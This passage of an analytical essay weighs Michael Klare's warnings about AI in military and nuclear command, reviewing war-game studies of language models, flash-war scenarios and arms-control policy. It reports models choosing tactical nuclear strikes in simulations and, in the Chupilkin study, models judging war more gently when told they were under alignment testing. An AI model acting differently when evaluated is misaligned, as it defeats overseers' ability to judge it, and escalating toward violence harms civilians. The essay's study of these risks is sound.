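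The case is also only one example of a person doubting a machine. Earlier that month, Soviet air defenses shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over their territory, apparently taking it for an American spy plane, and killed all 269 people aboard. Humans made the decision to fire. Also in 1983, American participants in a war game called Proud Prophet ended up in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the result shocked them and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

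People therefore fail in much the way Klare expects machines to. Evidence would support his warning only if it showed that machines do worse than people in the same crisis, or make people do worse.

### Do language models favor escalation?

In March 2026 Klare wrote that Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama had all shown "a tendency to favor escalatory actions" in war games, including hasty use of nuclear weapons. He named no study, but the three models match those in Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which is probably his main source. Payne's experiment came out a month before Klare's essay but used Google's Gemini instead of Llama.

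Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each simulation, a single model played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers used three starting points (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly. But according to the summary in Fujimoto and Benz (2026), *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Klare's sentence fairly describes the direction of the results but exaggerates their strength. The results also come from models that are now long out of date.

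Newer models gave stranger results when Payne ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, and a model chose it deliberately only once. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

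In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make a single decision, whether to launch against an opponent that could not retaliate, and ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention civilians. Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the AI company Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. Their escalation questions gave the models nothing to win and offered five choices, from no escalation to nuclear use.

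GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and the rate at which it used nuclear weapons varied enormously:

| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One last move, no retaliation possible, prompt in English | 100% of runs |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Payne | Crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single request for advice | Under 2% of answers |

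These rates are not quite comparable, because a game gives a model many turns in which to use a weapon and a single answer gives it only one chance. Even so, it makes little sense to discuss GPT-5.2's "tendency" without saying what it was asked to do. The most warlike results come from games that reward victory, and a model that launches in Touchent's scenario is making the winning move. The deadline result should worry Klare's readers more, since a real crisis may well have a deadline. Payne cautions that his deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the story.

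Jensen and colleagues' results don't show that models are peaceful either. The models threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of answers about escalation. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. That gap might reflect bias or real differences in doctrine, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

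Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the calm version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Telling it to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But wording can make escalation more likely too, in ways a staff officer would be unlikely to guess. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in a scenario where it was already winning. The figure rose to 93 percent when he added an instruction to do all its reasoning in English, but was 37 percent when the instruction named Japanese instead.

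### Compared with people

Only a few studies compare language models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the responses of 107 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan with those of language models simulating the same players. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with details of the scenario. This is the best direct support for Klare's view, but the models tested are now old.

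A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with graduate students in four classroom simulations, one of them about China and Taiwan. The models received the same briefings and choices as the students. In the first round, the two closest models picked the same action as the students slightly more than half the time. In the second round, no model matched the students more than a third of the time. Both models and students chose harsher actions as the simulations went on, and the students fell somewhere in the middle of the range. The models mainly cited cooperation and stability to justify their choices, even as those choices grew harsher.

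Language models have shown restraint in some simulations. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of scenarios that included a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and came when a side was about to lose the conventional war, much as in his exercises with human players. He had supplied the model with doctrine and past cases and required it to weigh escalation against restraint, which may account for some of the result. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), 93 percent of paths in a model's replay of the Cuban Missile Crisis ended in de-escalation. That is weak evidence, because any language model's training data includes accounts of how the crisis ended.

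### From the game to the headquarters

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models show how language models behave but very little about how human leaders would. That matters less for Klare, who wants to know what the software would recommend. But none of these experiments tested the software a headquarters would use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, or had an officer receive its recommendations. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs its own evaluation, and the Pentagon has not published one for Maven.

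Even a good evaluation could mislead, because a model that recognizes a safety test could look gentler in the test than it would in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 judgments. For half of them, he added a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for every model. The most important factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 of them with it.

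Klare's 2020 statement that machines cannot assess intent or context is no longer true as he wrote it. Payne's models discussed their opponents' motives at length and often predicted their moves well. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of explanations, a quarter of those written on China's behalf mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the models are not reliable. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another threat and was hit.

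On average, GPT-5.2 expected too little aggression from its opponents and Gemini too much, while Claude was close to neutral. Klare worries that a machine might report an attack where there is none, but a commander could also lose a fleet by trusting one that classified a real attack as a bluff.

Another part of the problem is missing information, which better reasoning would not fix. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and disclosed this only to that model. The rival had no way to know it was an accident, and neither would a human in its place. After a collision off Taiwan, the most important fact might be a phone call in which one president assured the other that it was a mistake. An admiral could hear about that call from Washington, but the software would have that information only if somebody had entered it.

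## Escalation between automated forces and the link to nuclear weapons

An admiral can slow a crisis down by waiting for news before acting. Klare most fears a crisis in which China or Russia also has robot generals, and each side's software reacts to the other's before people can step in. He calls this a "flash war".

### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares escalation between automated forces to the events of May 6, 2010, when computer-driven trading set off a fall of about 10 percent in the US stock market. Programs sold as prices fell, which pushed prices lower and led other programs to sell. Scharre worries, in words Klare quotes, that opposing forces could "become trapped in a cascade of escalating engagements".

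Klare's 2020 article in *Arms Control Today* gives the military version in most detail:

1. One country's software misreads an enemy movement and reports that an attack is imminent.
2. Other computers order preparations for a retaliatory strike.
3. The enemy's software detects those preparations and orders its own.
4. These seem to confirm the first report, and the cycle speeds up until it ends in nuclear war.

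Escalation can begin with a single mistake, after which each system's reports that the other side is preparing to strike can be accurate. Testing either system alone would therefore miss the problem, and rival powers are not going to test their command software together. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and led by Robert Work and former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned of "untested complexities of interaction" between AI-enabled weapons. The commission wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

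The comparison with the market is weaker on speed. A trading program completes a sale in a fraction of a second, while a carrier group takes days to cross the Pacific, a bomber takes hours, and even a short-range missile takes minutes. Most moves in a military crisis therefore leave time for governments to contact each other. A panelist at a February 2026 roundtable, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), argued that this delay is useful because diplomacy through human channels makes governments move more slowly and with more restraint. The comparison holds best for cyberattacks, jamming and automatic defense against incoming missiles, where machines already act faster than people can.

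Trading programs also had the authority to trade. In the warning Klare quotes, Scharre refers to "autonomous weapons", which can fire by themselves, but Klare extends the warning to command systems, which for now mostly advise. If an officer must approve each step, escalation can go no faster than officers approve it. It could still happen, over hours instead of seconds, if officers on both sides kept approving what the software proposed.

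A war would also be harder to reverse or stop than a market crash. Exchanges canceled thousands of the most extreme trades from that afternoon, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. An exchange can also halt trading for everyone at once, while no comparable institution can halt both the American and Chinese militaries. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in Chicago's futures market was enough to stop the slide, and regulators later added automatic halts, or "circuit breakers", for individual stocks.

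Klare (2024), *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*, also warns about drone swarms whose members coordinate with each other and might adopt tactics nobody programmed, which engineers call "emergent behavior". Klare fears that a swarm could destroy communications serving an enemy's nuclear forces, but he gives no example of a swarm escalating a fight against its commanders' wishes.

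### Russian and Chinese command systems

A flash war between robot generals would require both sides to have one, and there is little public evidence that Russia or China does. Klare names one system in each country. Russia opened its National Defense Control Center in Moscow in 2014. By his account, it collects information on enemy moves, offers senior officers possible responses, and can start both nuclear and conventional operations. China's system is called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. According to a 2022 Pentagon report that Klare quotes, it would use AI and computer networks to "rapidly identify key vulnerabilities" in American forces and then strike them.

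Klare concedes that little is publicly known about the Russian and Chinese systems, but he then asks readers to imagine a war in which they command their countries' forces as JADC2 commands American ones. His own descriptions don't support that picture. The Russian center is a command post where officers receive advice, and the Chinese term refers to a way of fighting rather than a machine. For China, his 2020 article relied on a study of what Chinese strategists had written about AI, which is better evidence of what they hoped for than of what the army has built.

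The closest publicly known system to a robot general is Perimeter, which Soviet leaders ordered during the Cold War because they feared an American first strike would kill them before they could respond. If Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion and could not reach Moscow, it would alert launch officers, who already had permission to retaliate without further orders. Klare cites Russian media reports that the system still exists and uses some form of AI. As he describes it, Perimeter left the launch itself to people, but it shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders might give away launch authority in advance.

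### What "intertwined" means

American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that warns of an attack and carries the president's orders to bombers, submarines and missile crews. It is old, and the Pentagon is replacing much of it. The request for fiscal 2021 was $7 billion, the largest item in that year's nuclear modernization budget. In 2020 Klare put the ten-year cost at $77 billion, and in 2026 he put it at $154 billion. These sums are a poor guide to how much automation is planned. Klare pointed out that the goals in the 2018 policy review behind the overhaul included better warning, protection against cyberattack and decision-support technology, but not more automation.

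Klare bases the link between JADC2 and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) on a 2020 interview with General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former commander of US nuclear forces. Hyten said that "JADC2 and NC3 are intertwined" and that each "has to inform" the other. He added that some parts of NC3 would have to stay separate "because of the unique nature of the nuclear business". Klare reported that qualification in *Arms Control Today* but left it out in 2023, when he wrote that the link could give computers "significant control" over the nuclear arsenal.

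Hyten's word could cover three very different arrangements:

- **Shared data.** Reports from a conventional battle flow into the systems that assess the nuclear threat. A mistaken track from a targeting program could then make a nuclear attack look more likely.
- **Shared infrastructure.** The same satellites, radars and communications links serve both kinds of forces. An enemy that attacks them to win a conventional battle may seem to be preparing a nuclear one.
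- **Delegated launch authority.** Software may order the use of a nuclear weapon without a person's decision.

Hyten was describing the first two. The third would need a separate decision, and nothing he said implies one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) similarly distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's authority over the weapons, from NC3, the people, equipment and procedures that carry it out. Connecting more machines to NC3 does not transfer the president's authority to them.

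Using the same warning and communications links for conventional and nuclear forces is dangerous even without AI. In *Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2023) calls this "entanglement," a term he takes from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment. The major powers share these links because it is cheaper and easier. In a war, one side might disable the other's links with a cyberattack to blind its conventional forces. The victim, suddenly losing contact with its nuclear forces too, might launch its nuclear weapons before it lost the chance.

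### The Taiwan scenario

In Klare's 2023 scenario, American and Chinese forces clash in the South China Sea or near Taiwan, and the fighting grows. JADC2 orders heavy bombardment of bases and command systems in China. China hits American facilities in return, and JADC2 makes a "lightning decision" to retaliate with tactical nuclear weapons.

The ending is fiction as a description of what the intertwined networks could do. The bombardment, as in Klare's 2020 Taiwan example, depends on an authority to fire that no American headquarters program is publicly known to have. The nuclear strike would require far more, because only the president can order one, and the weapons are bombs on aircraft or low-yield warheads on submarine missiles, so a crew would have to authenticate the order and carry it out.

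The same clash could turn nuclear through shared data and infrastructure alone, even if people make every decision. Suppose targeting software recommends strikes on launchers for the DF-17, a Chinese missile that Klare's report says can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and on a communications center behind them. American officers approve the strikes, believing both are purely conventional targets. Chinese leaders see an attack on part of their nuclear deterrent and move other nuclear missiles out of their bases. American sensors detect the movement, and software adds it to the nuclear warning picture alongside the battle reports. The president then hears that China may be about to launch and receives a list of possible responses.

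Most of this version appears in Klare's 2020 article, where he warns that data from JADC2 could alter the assessment of the nuclear threat, raise the alert level, and make "inadvertent or precipitous" nuclear use more likely. His popular essays would have been more convincing if he had kept to this version.

### Who wants AI in nuclear command?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued for something close to delegated launch authority. They wrote on the website War on the Rocks that new weapons might leave American leaders too little time to respond to an attack, so the country might need an AI-based system "with predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". The idea has some logic as deterrence, because an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the president. But a false alarm could also lead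 such a system to start a nuclear war. Submarines weaken the case for taking that risk, because as long as they can survive a first strike, the United States can wait to confirm an attack and still retaliate.

At a Georgetown University conference in September 2019, Klare asked Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whether he had doubts about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan called himself as strong a supporter of military AI as anyone could find, "but there is one area where I pause". He rejected the claim that the United States needed an automated launch system: "My immediate answer is, 'No. We do not.'" He did not reject all use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), since he also asked for "a lot of time to test and evaluate".

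By 2025 Shanahan had retired from the military and had come to think automated launch was the easier problem, because governments understand it and can prohibit it. He worries more about AI in systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks also feed into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports for an ordinary briefing, and a sentence from that briefing might end up in an assessment that reaches the president, with no sign of where it came from. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. He also points out that AI able to find mobile launchers or submarines could make the country that owns them fear a disarming strike and launch first, even if the AI had no connection to any country's nuclear command.

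Experts disagree about how much AI is already used in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate it directly, though he thought its use in neighboring systems was "all but certain". Six months later, Klare wrote that AI was entering "every aspect of NC3", including missile tracking and the generation of possible responses. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

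Klare's "every aspect" goes beyond this evidence. But Scharre and Depp's account is only partly reassuring, since planning and intelligence analysis are where Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions unnoticed. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Congress that AI, used to analyze large streams of data, was "now integral" to the command's mission.

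Some uses of AI could make nuclear war less likely. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research, participants favored using AI for maintenance, for finding weaknesses in software, and for helping to verify arms agreements. They saw extreme risks in using it to advise on launch decisions. Early warning was harder to classify, because better analysis of sensor data could expose a false alarm, but combining more data automatically could also create one. The federation recommends starting with the safer uses and watching for "function creep", in which a tool bought for monitoring gradually comes to be used for making decisions.

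### Promises and laws by late 2026

In a nonbinding statement in Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Edge Singapore reported that Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told reporters the statement did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand its weapons to AI. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the statement helpful because it eased such concerns. Its wording rules out delegating launch authority to AI but does not address shared data or shared infrastructure.

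*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects the official wording on AI and nuclear weapons. A 2024 law made it US policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. In 2026 the United States told a conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that commitment to the analysis the president receives. Russia told the same conference that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Neither government has explained how outsiders could verify its statement.

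In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its own version of the annual bill by mid-October, but the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final text.

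President Donald Trump has since reached a broader understanding with Xi. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remarks extend the principle to conventional war, which the Lima statement did not cover, but they do not mention nuclear weapons. Under his wording, an officer who approved every strike within seconds would count as "involved". The remarks are also only one official's account, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that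 neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

### Klare's remedies

In 2020 Klare asked Congress to oversee the automation of nuclear command more actively and to question whether each proposed innovation was worth having. Of the remedies, this one has made the most progress. Besides the proposed nuclear ban, the Senate draft would require covered systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and would set up a database of failures and near misses. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to assess its major AI systems, though not until January 2028. There may be too few testers to make such rules work, because the Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department proposed to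 cut by two-thirds.

Klare wants the United States, Russia and China to discuss formal limits on hypersonic missiles, since using them to strike radars or command posts early in a war could look like the start of a nuclear attack. In 2023 he acknowledged that the three countries had no established forum for this. The United States had paused its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and had no equivalent talks with China. Trading limits would also be hard because, by his account, the United States wants the missiles for regional, conventional wars, while Russia and China also want them for nuclear use. The last treaty capping American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and a new agreement on one class of missile looks unlikely.

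**Talks among the great powers.** Klare has proposed that the three powers discuss the risks of automated nuclear command and technical steps to prevent an accidental war. In his 2023 report, he suggests starting with unofficial meetings of experts, then moving to confidence-building measures and later to formal agreements. CNAS (2026) similarly proposed moving the discussion of nuclear AI to working-level experts. The new AI channel might eventually allow such discussions between Washington and Beijing. There is less basis for talks on nuclear weapons themselves. After visiting Beijing in May, Trump said he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearization, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement did not mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*,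 Kimball (2026) wrote in September that the nuclear powers had still held no sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice.

Klare also discusses the National Security Commission on AI's proposal for "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop machines from escalating a conflict by themselves. By his count, the commission gave four pages of a 756-page report to reducing such risks. A tripwire might, for example, freeze a targeting program and call in a senior officer whenever a proposed target was on a list of sites connected to nuclear forces. The list would be only as accurate as American knowledge of which Chinese command posts serve which missiles. Each country would also have to trust that the other had installed its tripwires and left them on, because satellites can count missile silos but can't inspect software. Even without an agreement, though, a country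 could use tripwires to protect itself from its own mistakes. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and credits Klare's research, suggests the simpler barrier of keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority.

In 2020 Klare wrote that humans "must exercise ultimate control" over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2026 he went further, calling for humans to keep "oversight over every step in the nuclear decision-making process". The first demand matches the stated positions of the United States, Russia and China. The second is close to the American promise about "informing" the president's decisions, but it is much harder to carry out. Machines have long done some of the steps, such as detecting a launch, and no person can redo a radar's calculations in a crisis. To oversee those steps, officers would have to know which conclusions came from software,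 see the evidence behind them, and have another source to check them against. Extending human control to all war-making systems would raise the same difficulty many times a day, for every recommended target.
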